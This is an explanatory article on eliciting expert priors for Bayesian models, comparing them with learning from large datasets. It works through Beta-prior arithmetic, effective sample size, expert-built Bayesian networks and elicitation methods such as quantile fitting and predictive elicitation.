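# Eliciting expert knowledge for Bayesian models instead of learning from large datasets

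## What a prior is and what it means to elicit one

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity, such as the share of patients who will respond to a drug. The analysis starts with a prior distribution (or "prior"), which states those beliefs before the current data come in, and uses the data to produce a revised distribution. A prior can be based on earlier studies, a statistical convention, or the knowledge of an expert. Prior elicitation is a structured process of questioning an expert and turning the answers into a prior distribution.

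Bayesian models rest on a theorem by Thomas Bayes, which was published in the eighteenth century after his death and extended by Pierre-Simon Laplace. According to *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), methods that define probability as a long-run frequency dominated the twentieth century until faster computation brought Bayesian analysis back near its end. Research on elicitation goes back to the 1960s, but the practice has not caught on widely. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, estimate that only a tiny fraction of the people who build probabilistic models use dedicated elicitation tools.

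Elicitation is most attractive where observations are scarce or expensive. A neural network usually starts without an expert's prior and learns from examples instead, often a great many. We can partly calculate how many examples an expert could save, starting with Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and a doctor's prior

Write θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

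Here p(θ) is the prior, and p(y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed data for each possible value of θ. The result, p(θ | y), is the posterior distribution, or posterior. The denominator p(y) is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior's probabilities add up to one. So the rule multiplies how plausible each value was beforehand by how well it predicted the data, then rescales.

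Suppose a doctor expects a treatment to work in about 30% of patients, and a Beta(6, 14) distribution matches her uncertainty. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and its height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b), which here is 6/20, or 0.30. The standard deviation here is 0.10, so she considers a rate of 0.2 or 0.4 entirely possible and a rate of 0.7 very unlikely.

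Now 20 patients take the treatment and 12 respond. If each patient responds independently and with the same probability, the likelihood is proportional to θ^12 × (1−θ)^8. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents, which gives a Beta(18, 22) posterior with a mean of 18/40, or 0.45. This is halfway between the 30% response rate the doctor expected and the 60% observed in the trial.

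The posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observed rate because the doctor's prior counts as much as 20 patients. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, describes the two numbers in a Beta prior as "pseudo-counts". The calculation works as if the doctor had already seen 6 patients respond and 14 fail to respond. The sum of these counts is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. With n real patients, the posterior mean gives the prior mean a weight of 20/(20+n) and the observed rate a weight of n/(20+n).

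| Responses observed | Distribution | Weight on the prior mean | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(6, 14) | 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | Beta(18, 22) | 50% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 120 of 200 | Beta(126, 94) | 9% | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1,200 of 2,000 | Beta(1206, 814) | 1% | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The centre of a prior (its best guess) and its scale (how uncertain that guess is) are separate choices. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* defines a Beta prior by its mean p and effective sample size m, which gives a variance of p(1−p)/(m+1). A second doctor with the same best guess of 0.30 but ten times the confidence would have a Beta(60, 140) prior. The same 12 responses in 20 would move her best guess only to 0.33.

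### Effective sample size outside the textbook

In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks companies to document a prior's influence and lists effective sample size, in equivalent patients, among the ways to do it. Most priors are not Beta distributions, whose parameters can be read as counts, so statisticians need a more general definition. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, describe one, the number of observations needed to make a much vaguer version of the expert's prior as informative as the original. They also recommend showing experts this number, because an expert's prior may unintentionally imply as much knowledge as a 200-patient trial, which the expert would never claim to have.

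Noor, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, brought together 11 gastroenterologists and 5 statisticians to set priors for treating perianal fistulas, a severe complication of Crohn's disease that has had few dedicated trials. With the published evidence available to them, the group agreed on Beta(2.16, 7.57) for the probability of remission after one year on placebo. This prior has a mean of 0.22 and an effective sample size of about 10 (the sum of its two parameters), so it carries about as much weight as data from ten patients.

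The group's prior for the effect of the drug upadacitinib relative to placebo was a normal distribution, and its effective sample size is less stable. Noor and colleagues equate this prior with 5 patients if the trial's outcome measure has a standard deviation of 3.5, and with 22 if it is 8. The experts' opinion is the same in both cases, but each patient provides less information when the outcome is noisier, so it takes more patients to match that opinion. A large effective sample size can therefore reflect noisy data as much as a confident expert.

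The number also doesn't measure whether the expert is right. An expert's prior can carry as much weight as data from 20 patients and still be wrong. How useful the prior is in that case is a separate problem.

### Why data eventually win, and when they cannot

In the table, the doctor's prior counts as 20 patients however large the trial grows, so its weight in the answer shrinks towards zero. This also happens beyond the Beta example. Sosa and colleagues explain that in standard models with a fixed number of unknowns, the posterior settles around the value that best fits the data, as long as the prior is continuous and above zero near the true value. Two doctors who disagree at the start will therefore end up close together if they accept the same likelihood and see enough patients.

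The usual advice is to assign zero prior probability only to values that really are impossible. Suppose the doctor had ruled out any response rate above 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so those rates would keep zero probability whatever the trial found. If 120 of 200 patients then responded, her posterior would concentrate near 0.5, and more patients responding at the same rate would concentrate it further, even though the observed rate is 0.6.

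A less extreme problem is prior-data conflict, where the data fall in a range that the prior made very unlikely. The worked example comes close to this. Before the trial, the doctor's prior implied about 6 responses in 20, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the 12 observed were roughly two standard deviations above that. Bayes' rule still gave 0.45, with no indication of a mismatch. An analyst has to check for conflict separately, and in its guidance the FDA asks companies to simulate it before a trial starts.

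### What an expert can supply

An elicitation has at least two roles. The expert knows the subject and need not know any statistics. The facilitator runs the elicitation and translates between the expert and the model. Mikkola and colleagues note that one person often acts as both facilitator and statistician, and that in some methods software does the facilitating. The translation is real work. In the Crohn's exercise each gastroenterologist filled in a questionnaire and then went through the answers with a statistician, and some changed them because they had misread a question or had only now understood what a probability curve meant. (How to question experts well is a subject of its own.)

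It helps to separate three kinds of expert knowledge, because an expert may have plenty of one and little of another.

Some expert knowledge is about structure, meaning which variables matter and how they connect. Before anyone in the Crohn's project gave a probability, a steering committee had chosen the outcome (remission at one year, judged by clinical signs) and the treatments to compare. The group also decided, based on experience with related drugs, to give one shared prior to a class of newer drugs, including two not yet licensed for the disease in the UK. The model tied each drug's remission rate to the placebo rate, so an error in the placebo prior would carry over into all seven treatments. These choices all shape the result, even though none of them appears as a number in the final priors.

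Many experts who would balk at giving a percentage can say at once whether a treatment helps or harms, or whether risk rises or falls with age. The size of an effect is harder to elicit because the expert has to say both how large it is and how unsure she is about it. In the Crohn's example, the experts were equally confident about the direction of two drugs' effects but not about their size. By the published figures, the priors for adalimumab and intravenous infliximab each gave the drug about an 80% probability of beating placebo. But at the midpoint of its prior, infliximab multiplies the odds of remission by nearly 7, compared with 2.3 for adalimumab. The infliximab prior is also more than twice as wide on the scale the model used, although the organisers had expected the experts to be surest about that drug.

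### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many examples, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the later ones to things like faces, though nobody programmed them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training a general-purpose system involves billions or trillions of examples.

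A neural network needs many examples largely because it assumes so little. A vast number of weight settings fit a small dataset, but most would do badly on new cases, and only more data can rule them out. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that when the set of candidate solutions is smaller, each new observation narrows it down faster. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, shrink the set by removing connections and making many of the remaining ones share weights. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Vision transformers, a newer design, lack these assumptions, and *IBiT* (2025) cites a requirement of 14 million to 300 million training images before they outperform convolutional networks.

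But a very flexible model with many weights can still learn from few examples if it is biased towards simple answers. Wilson fitted curves with up to 15 adjustable terms to datasets of different sizes, adding a penalty that grew with the complexity of the term. At every size, the penalised curve did as well as or better than both a simple curve and an unpenalised complex one. A Bayesian prior on a model's parameters is one way to add this bias.

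### Every learner assumes something

Machine-learning researchers call such leanings inductive bias, meaning the assumptions, stated or built in, that make a learning method favor some explanations of the data over others. Every learning method needs an inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the basic reason: logic alone does not require any connection between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not. We can't infer anything about a twenty-first patient from 12 responses in 20 unless we assume that the patients are alike in some relevant way. The doctor's likelihood already contained this assumption, independently of her prior.

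Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that the assumptions which make a method succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others, and that a Bayesian analysis helps to locate those assumptions in the prior. This also applies to neural networks. He discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's weights at random, before any training, and found that the functions it computed were mostly simple. The network had something like a prior, though no expert had stated it. Sterkenburg treats this finding as only a starting point, since one still has to ask for which kinds of data a bias toward simplicity is the right assumption.

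Conventional statistics relies on assumptions no less than Bayesian statistics does. Ji points out that planning an ordinary clinical trial means guessing the response rate in the control group and the size of the effect, usually from earlier studies or clinical judgement. These guesses determine how many patients the trial recruits, but the analysis then doesn't account for their uncertainty.

People disagree about where the assumptions should come from and whether anyone should have to write them down. Advocates of elicitation want them from people who know the subject, as explicit probabilities that others can inspect and dispute. Those who favour learning from large datasets prefer to assume little about the subject and learn the rest from examples. Many Bayesians use priors without expert opinion, either choosing deliberately broad distributions or setting the prior from the data. Others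 want to build expert knowledge into neural networks so that they need fewer examples.

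## The case for building models on expert knowledge

Advocates of elicitation usually define a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something. On this view, the probability that a coin lands heads describes someone's opinion about the toss rather than a property of the coin, such as its weight. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, dates the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and credits Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage with developing it. Dennis Lindley later became one of its best-known defenders in Britain. These subjective Bayesians regard every prior as somebody's belief, so they have to decide whose belief to use and how carefully to state it.

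Subjective probabilities still have to obey rules, which de Finetti justified using bets. Suppose a doctor regards 30p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a treatment works on the next patient, and 80p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it fails. Someone can sell her both tickets for £1.10, and she will lose 10p whatever happens, because only one ticket will pay out. She can avoid a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1, as the probabilities must. Similar bets yield the other rules of probability.

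These rules make beliefs consistent, but not well informed. In a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Free stats textbook*, the statistician Jay Kadane tells readers that their answers about uncertainty can differ from those of someone with the same information. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could also set consistent prices for the doctor's tickets. A useful prior has to come from a person who knows the subject.

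### Knowledge left out is evidence thrown away

Goldstein (2006) argues in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. In his simplest example, two people each get 9 out of 10 answers right, Joan by tasting whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry, he claims, by foreseeing coin flips through extrasensory perception. Someone guessing would score 9 or more about 1% of the time, so a standard significance test gives the same result for both. Goldstein still finds Joan's claim fairly convincing and Harry's not at all.

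Bayes' rule can justify this. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone with a real ability would be right 90% of the time. A score of 9 is then about 40 times as probable from ability as from guesswork. If Joan had a 50% chance of being genuine before the test, her chance is now about 98%. If Harry's chance was one in a million, it is now about one in 25,000. An analyst who ignored all prior knowledge about tea and coins would have to treat the two cases alike.

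Some of Goldstein's students thought that Harry might well have ESP, which raises the objection that a conclusion shouldn't depend on who does the analysis. Goldstein responds by breaking the disagreement into parts. An analyst gives separate probabilities for ESP existing, for Harry having it, and for cheating or a flaw in the experiment. Two people who disagree about Harry can then see which of these they disagree about. For published science, Goldstein recommends working out the conclusions that follow from the whole range of reasonable priors, and calling a claim proven only if the evidence would convince someone holding any prior in that range. This answers much of the objection, although someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

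Goldstein concedes that the betting arguments don't prove that people must change their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because people usually learn things during a study that they had not anticipated. He treats a Bayesian analysis as an imperfect but informative model of how beliefs change, much like a climate model is for the climate.

### Judgement enters every analysis

Frequentist methods avoid priors but still depend on judgment. Frequentists make guesses when planning a trial, and they have to choose a model, an estimator and a test, which competent people do differently. Brownstein, Louis and colleagues (2019), some of whom work in the frequentist tradition, therefore reject the contrast that critics often draw between elicited priors and methods that rely on the data alone, in *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making*.

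The Love Canal case, retold in *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (Brownstein, 2018), shows how much the choice of comparison can affect a study's conclusion. Love Canal was a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls with a chemical waste site. Investigators first tested whether people who lived closer to the site were less healthy, and wrongly concluded that the area was safe. A scientist with detailed observations from residents helped to find the mistake. A second investigation compared homes over former stream beds with homes on dry land, and found a strong association between living over the stream beds and ill health. The decisive judgement was which homes to compare, and it would have mattered in any statistical analysis, Bayesian or not.

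Goldstein's example of a hidden judgement comes from a British murder trial. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two babies in a family like the defendant's both dying of cot death was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of a single death, about one in 8,500. Squaring is only valid if the two deaths are independent, which is a strong assumption about brothers who share genes and a home. The court wrongly jailed the mother. Goldstein worries that a more sophisticated analysis with an "objective" label could contain essentially the same error where only a specialist would find it.

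O'Hagan describes expert elicitation as "subjective but scientific". A prior is a personal judgement, but experts can base it on evidence, give reasons for it and write it down where others can dispute it. Brownstein and colleagues avoid the word "opinion" because an opinion may express only a preference. O'Hagan accepts that experts are prone to biases, including overconfidence, and wants structured procedures to limit them. He also accepts that elicitation takes a lot of time from the people involved, but argues that equally informative experimental data of the same quality would almost always cost much more. That comparison depends on how good the experts' information is.

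### Where no large dataset can exist

For some questions, no amount of money can produce enough data. Brownstein points out that a rare disease may have too few patients for a trial of the usual size, which is why the MYPAN trial, in a rare childhood disease of the arteries, used elicited priors. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* notes that many large engineering projects are essentially unique, so there is little experience of how their components perform together. The nuclear industry has used elicitation extensively.

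Rare failures are hard to estimate from operating records alone, and a new technology has no records. To show with 95% confidence that a failure's yearly probability is below p, an operator needs about 3/p years of records without that failure. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 years of operation at a single plant. Pooling records from many plants helps only if the plants are alike, and someone has to judge whether they are.

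Goldstein reports two industrial cases in which some data existed but were expensive. Working with the telecoms company BT, his group asked software testers about the likely causes of failure and used their beliefs to choose tests. Eight tests chosen this way were more efficient than 233 designed by the company's experienced testing team. In the other case, engineers needed to adjust a computer model of an oil field with 650 wells until it matched the field's history. The best previous match had taken one person a year. Software based on the Durham group's method found a match four times as good, by the oil company's measure, in 32 runs of four hours each.

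These success stories come from the people who developed the methods, and the company that supplied the oil software reported the second. Part of the gain also came from better calculation. Goldstein says the testers knew how software fails but could not work out by hand which combination of tests would reveal the most.

### Experts can also draw the model

In the fullest version of the position, experts supply the structure of the model as well as beliefs about its quantities. The structure is often a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a probability table that gives the chance of every value of its variable for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it.

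Suppose that 10% of the patients at a clinic have flu and 5% have pneumonia, independently of each other. Both illnesses cause fever, so the network has an arrow from each of them to fever. It also has an arrow from pneumonia to an abnormal chest X-ray, which occurs in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. A doctor fills in the table for fever:

| Flu | Pneumonia | Probability of fever |
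|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 0.73 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

The probability of any complete description of a patient is a product of entries from the tables:

P(flu, pneumonia, fever, X-ray) = P(flu) × P(pneumonia) × P(fever | flu, pneumonia) × P(X-ray | pneumonia)

Software can use this to calculate the probability of any variable given any others. If a patient arrives with a fever, the probability of pneumonia rises from 5% to 19%. A positive flu test then lowers it to 6%, because flu already accounts for the fever. If the patient had a fever and an abnormal X-ray but no flu test, the probability would be 81%.

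The network has no arrow from flu to the X-ray, which means that once the doctor knows whether the patient has pneumonia, knowing whether they have flu doesn't help predict the X-ray result. Because of such missing arrows, the network needs only 8 probabilities, while a table of every combination of the four variables would need 15.

### Noisy-OR and the counting problem

The saving disappears when one node has many parents. A yes/no effect with 10 yes/no causes needs a probability for each of the 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of causes. At a minute per question, the expert would need about 17 hours, and most of the questions would be about combinations of illnesses she has never seen in a patient.

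A noisy-OR rule replaces the table with one number per cause. Write λ_i for the probability that cause i, when present, is enough to produce the effect without help from the others. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − λ_0) × ∏(1 − λ_i)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. The extra term λ_0, called the leak, is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect. Ten causes need 10 numbers, or 11 with a leak.

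The fever table follows this rule, with a leak of 0.10 and strengths of 0.8 for flu and 0.7 for pneumonia. For a patient with both illnesses, the probability of fever is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.95. The facilitator must word the questions carefully. A doctor who says that 82% of flu patients without pneumonia have a fever has included fevers from other sources, so the facilitator must remove the leak to get 0.8.

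Noisy-OR lets an expert avoid a thousand questions by making substantial assumptions about how the causes combine. It assumes that each cause works through its own mechanism, that the mechanisms succeed or fail independently, and that a cause can only make the effect more likely. It would therefore be wrong for two drugs that are harmless separately and dangerous together, or for a vaccine that blocks one of the other causes.

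### The "smart data" argument

Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, computer scientists at Queen Mary University of London, have argued for expert-built networks under the slogan "smart data". *The limitations of machine learning* (2018), on one of their group's blogs, defines the term as relevant data combined with expert judgement, including an understanding of causes. Fenton's *Moving from big data and machine learning to smart data* (2015) uses a marketing example to argue that learning from big data alone is bound to be inadequate. Both men were directors of Agena, a company that makes software for building these networks, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

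The best argument for using expert knowledge is that it helps identify causes. *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning* (Constantinou, Guo and Kitson, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that concludes that a dancer's moves influence the music. More data of the same kind may not correct this error, because if A causes B and B causes C, the variables can have exactly the same statistical pattern as if C caused B and B caused A. An algorithm that only observes the variables can at best narrow the answer down to a group of causal diagrams that fit the data equally well. A person who knows that music sets the rhythm for dancing can choose between those diagrams immediately. The choice matters for decisions, because the wrong diagram would imply that stopping the dancer could stop the music.

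Experts can also add factors that the dataset omits. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2016), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Data in Bayesian Networks*, show how to do this without contradicting the data. Suppose the records show an average return of 6% on an investment but don't include the state of the economy. An investor adds it to the model, believing that the economy shrinks one year in five and that the investment then loses 2%. The return in the other years must average 8%, since 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 8 = 6. The model now distinguishes good years from bad ones and its average still agrees with the data, though the accuracy of the split depends on her judgement.

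Some severely injured patients develop a clotting disorder that is hard to identify early. In *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, Perkins, Yet and colleagues based a Bayesian network on what clinicians know about the disorder's causes. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, they trained it on only 600 patients and tested it on new ones. This shows that the approach is workable with modest data. Establishing whether the experts' causal links were an advantage requires comparing them with links learned from the same patients.

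### Expert-built networks against learned ones

Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues (2013) made such a comparison in *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care*, using records of 117,426 English lung cancer patients to predict one-year survival from 12 other variables. Clinicians drew one network, algorithms learned several from the data, and a hybrid algorithm combined the data with the clinicians' views on timing or on which variables were related. The researchers filled in every network's probability tables from data, so the networks differed only in the arrows between variables. They repeatedly trained the networks on nine tenths of the patients and tested them on the rest.

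In *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, Eyre, House and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question with 11,739 households. Members of the local community served as the experts, saying which of 14 characteristics affected one another and which affected whether a household had enough to eat. The researchers again estimated the tables from data.

The lung cancer results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance. The food results are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

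| Source of the arrows | Lung cancer survival (AUC) | Food security (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0.749 | 0.1321 |
| Data only | 0.793 to 0.810 | 0.0851 |
| Data and experts | 0.805 to 0.806 | 0.0846 |

Experts working alone came last in both studies. The clinicians' network predicted the right outcome for 68% of patients, while predicting death for everyone would have been right for 67%. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses no causal diagram, had an AUC of 0.812. Sesen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians missed dependencies in the data. The counting problem may have contributed too. The clinicians' network had more arrows into survival than the hybrid algorithm's, and even 117,426 patients can be spread thinly over a very large table.

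Adding expert knowledge to the data made no difference to prediction in the cancer study and very little in the food study. On a stricter score in the food study, however, only the network that combined the two did better than simply predicting the overall rate of food insecurity. Its results for interventions were also more believable, since the expert-only and data-only networks both implied that raising employment would make households less food secure and the combined one did not. Eyre and colleagues call this very indirect evidence.

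These were large datasets, and "smart data" should help most with small ones. Constantinou and colleagues tested this by simulating between 100 and a million cases from six known networks and giving four algorithms some correct facts about the true diagram. Telling an algorithm where arrows were helped the most. Overall, these facts helped less as the data grew, although facts about which arrows were absent became more useful, probably because algorithms add more false arrows when they have more data. The simulated "expert" was never wrong, so the results show only how much perfect knowledge helps.

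Predictive accuracy is also an incomplete test of a causal model. Sesen and colleagues used one of their hybrid networks to choose the treatment with the best one-year survival for 4,020 patients. It chose surgery almost every time, even for advanced cancers that surgeons often can't operate on, probably because surgeons choose fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Fenton and Neil could fairly cite this as a failure of learning from data, but the network also included clinicians' knowledge of the order of events, which didn't prevent the mistake.

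### When the experts draw the wrong arrows

A wrong arrow does more harm the more firmly the expert imposes it. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) describes "soft" constraints, which work like an ordinary prior. An expert might give an arrow from A to B a probability of 0.8, leaving 0.1 for the reverse arrow and 0.1 for no arrow, and enough data can outweigh her opinion. A "hard" constraint requires or forbids the arrow outright, just as the doctor ruled out response rates above 0.5 by giving them zero probability. *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (2023) points out that a wrong hard constraint makes it impossible to learn the correct diagram and can distort other parts of the network.

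Hard constraints are nevertheless the more popular kind, according to Constantinou and colleagues, and modellers seldom check the experts' diagrams thoroughly. Eyre and colleagues checked more thoroughly than most. Their experts' network implied more than 8,000 statements that one variable is irrelevant to another once certain others are known. Eyre and colleagues asked a second panel from the same community about 34 of these, mostly counter-intuitive ones. The second panel rejected 11 and left two unanswered. The panels disagreed, for example, about whether the gender of the head of a household affects anything else.

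Data can expose some of these errors. If flu patients had more abnormal X-rays than other patients even after accounting for pneumonia, the clinic's network would need another arrow. But observational data cannot show which way an arrow should point when the reversed arrow fits equally well, and the case for using experts is strongest there. Testing the direction takes an experiment, and Eyre and colleagues judged that running their own on food security would be impractical and unethical.

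## How an expert's judgement becomes a prior distribution

A doctor can say which response rates would surprise her, but she is unlikely to know if her uncertainty matches a Beta(6, 14) distribution. The facilitator has to turn her answers into the numbers 6 and 14. Statisticians have well-studied ways of doing this for a single quantity. But most models contain several unknowns, some of which mean nothing to the expert, so the facilitator often has to ask about quantities the expert understands and work backwards to a prior for the unknowns.

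### Questions about a single quantity

Facilitators usually ask for quantiles, which are values that the unknown quantity has a given chance of falling below. One way to find them is bisection. The doctor first gives her median, the response rate that she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator then asks her to suppose that the true rate is below the median and to split that range into two equally likely parts, which gives her lower quartile. Splitting the range above the median in the same way gives her upper quartile. If she dislikes stating numbers, she can choose between bets on the true rate being above or below some value, and the facilitator adjusts the value until she has no preference.

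*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) reports an emerging consensus that facilitators should ask for quantiles or probabilities rather than variances. Mikkola and colleagues cite research showing that people are bad at estimating variances, and that their estimates of the mean of a skewed distribution drift towards the median. A facilitator can give a probability and ask for the matching value, or name a value, such as a response rate, and ask how likely the true rate is to be below it. In an experiment with 103 people, asking for the value worked slightly but consistently better.

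Suppose the doctor gives 0.29 as her median and, instead of quartiles, says there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.15 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.48. A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so it may not fit all three answers exactly. The usual solution is least squares. For each candidate distribution, software calculates the probability below each of the three values, subtracts the doctor's probability (5%, 50% or 95%), and adds up the squared differences. It keeps the candidate with the smallest total.

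| Distribution | Below 0.15 | Below 0.29 | Below 0.48 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answers | 5% | 50% | 95% | |
| Beta(3, 7) | 14% | 51% | 89% | 0.0121 |
| Beta(6, 14) | 5% | 49% | 95% | 0.0002 |
| Beta(12, 28) | 1% | 46% | 99% | 0.0046 |

All three candidates have a mean of 0.30, but Beta(3, 7) is too wide and Beta(12, 28) too narrow. The 5%, 50% and 95% points of Beta(6, 14) are 0.147, 0.293 and 0.476, which round to the doctor's answers. The third answer can reveal a bad fit. If she had said 0.80 instead of 0.48, no Beta distribution would have closely matched all three answers, and the facilitator would have had to go back to her or choose another family.

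The facilitator then gives feedback, preferably by showing the doctor a consequence of the fitted distribution that she hasn't already stated. For example, Beta(6, 14) implies an even chance that the response rate is between 0.23 and 0.37. If this range seems too narrow to her, she revises her answers and the software refits the distribution.

The facilitator can instead ask how her best guess would change if 12 of 20 imaginary patients responded. If it moves from 0.30 to 0.45, halfway to the imagined rate of 0.60, her prior counts as much as the 20 patients. This assumes that she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If she adjusts her guess too little, the calculation will make her look more certain than she is.

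Some software, such as the R package *bayprior* (2026), can still fit a Beta(a, b) distribution from a mean μ and a standard deviation s, using a + b = μ(1−μ)/s² − 1. In the package's example, a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give roughly Beta(7.6, 14.1). This is easy to calculate, but people are bad at judging standard deviations. The package also accepts quantiles.

In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the possible values into bins and gives the expert, say, 20 chips, each worth 5% of probability, to place in them. The doctor might put 3 chips on rates from 0.1 to 0.2, then 7, 6, 3 and 1 on the next four bins, which is again close to Beta(6, 14). She can see the shape of her belief as she builds it, though she can't express a 2% chance with chips worth 5%.

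The curve the software suggests also needs checking. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) used the web tool MATCH to place chips for the proportion of patients who develop blood clots. MATCH suggested a gamma distribution, which allows proportions greater than one.

### Why experts can't state regression coefficients

Now suppose the model describes how the risk of a complication depends on age. A standard choice for yes/no outcomes is logistic regression:

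log(risk / (1 − risk)) = β0 + β1 × age

The analyst needs a prior distribution for the coefficients β0 and β1. β0 is the log-odds of a complication for a newborn, whom this doctor may never treat, and β1 is the change in the log-odds per year of age. The meaning of a coefficient also changes if the analyst adds another variable to the model. Joseph Kadane and colleagues wrote in 1980 that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs" about parameters.

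Their alternative was predictive elicitation, which asks about outcomes the expert could observe. The doctor might say that the risk is 10% at age 50 and 30% at age 70. In log-odds these are −2.20 and −0.85, a rise of 1.35 over 20 years. That makes β1 about 0.07 and β0 about −5.6, a value she would be very unlikely to give if asked for it directly.

Her uncertainty about the two risks is converted into uncertainty about the coefficients in the same way. The facilitator elicits a distribution for each risk, using quantiles as before. A computer draws a pair of risks from these distributions, solves for the two coefficients, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting pairs of coefficients form the prior. Edward Bedrick and colleagues developed this method in 1996 and called it the "conditional means prior".

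The method also gives the correlation between the coefficients, which no expert would volunteer. If the doctor is equally unsure of both log-odds and treats them as independent, β0 and β1 have a correlation of −0.99, because a steeper line has to start lower to pass through the same region. But the independence assumption is doubtful, since a doctor who underestimates the risk at 50 may well underestimate it at 70 too. The number of questions also grows with the number of variables. Mikkola and colleagues say that the 1980 method can handle regressions with at least four input variables, but that using it for hundreds is infeasible.

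### Simulating the expert's answers

For more complicated models, nobody can solve for the coefficients directly. Modern methods instead search for a prior that reproduces the expert's answers, using the prior predictive distribution:

p(y | λ) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | λ) dθ

Here λ stands for the prior's own settings, or hyperparameters, which are 6 and 14 in the doctor's case. The formula averages the likelihood over the prior, which gives the outcomes that the model expects before it sees any data. The search works as follows:

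1. Choose starting values for λ.
2. Draw many values of θ from the prior and simulate outcomes from each.
3. Calculate from the simulated outcomes whatever the expert was asked for, such as the median in each group.
4. Measure the mismatch with her answers, adjust λ to reduce it, and return to step 2.

Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a Python package that does this. It measures the total mismatch as

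L(λ) = Σ w_m × D_m(t_m(λ), t̂_m)

where t̂_m is one of the expert's answers or a set of them, t_m(λ) is the simulated counterpart, D_m is a measure of the distance between them, and w_m is a weight. The package reduces L by gradient descent, the method that usually trains neural networks.

Their toy example has a continuous outcome in three groups. The model has an average for group 1 (β0), two differences from that average for groups 2 and 3 (β1 and β2), and a standard deviation σ for the variation between individuals. The coefficients have normal priors with a mean and a standard deviation each, and the prior for σ has a single setting, so λ contains seven numbers. The expert gives quartiles for the outcome in each group, and for the share of the variation that group membership explains:

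| Quantity | 25% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in group 1 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Outcome in group 2 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.07 |
| Outcome in group 3 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The package adjusted the seven settings 600 times, and Bockting and Bürkner ran this search five times with different random numbers. All five runs reproduced the expert's twelve answers. They also agreed on nearly all the settings, although the program had some difficulty with the scale of the prior for β1.

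Bockting and Bürkner then dropped the assumption that the priors were normal, and used a neural network to represent a joint prior of almost any shape. The five runs again reproduced the answers. Their priors had similar centres but substantially different scales, which determine how much data each prior is equivalent to.

### Why several priors match the same answers

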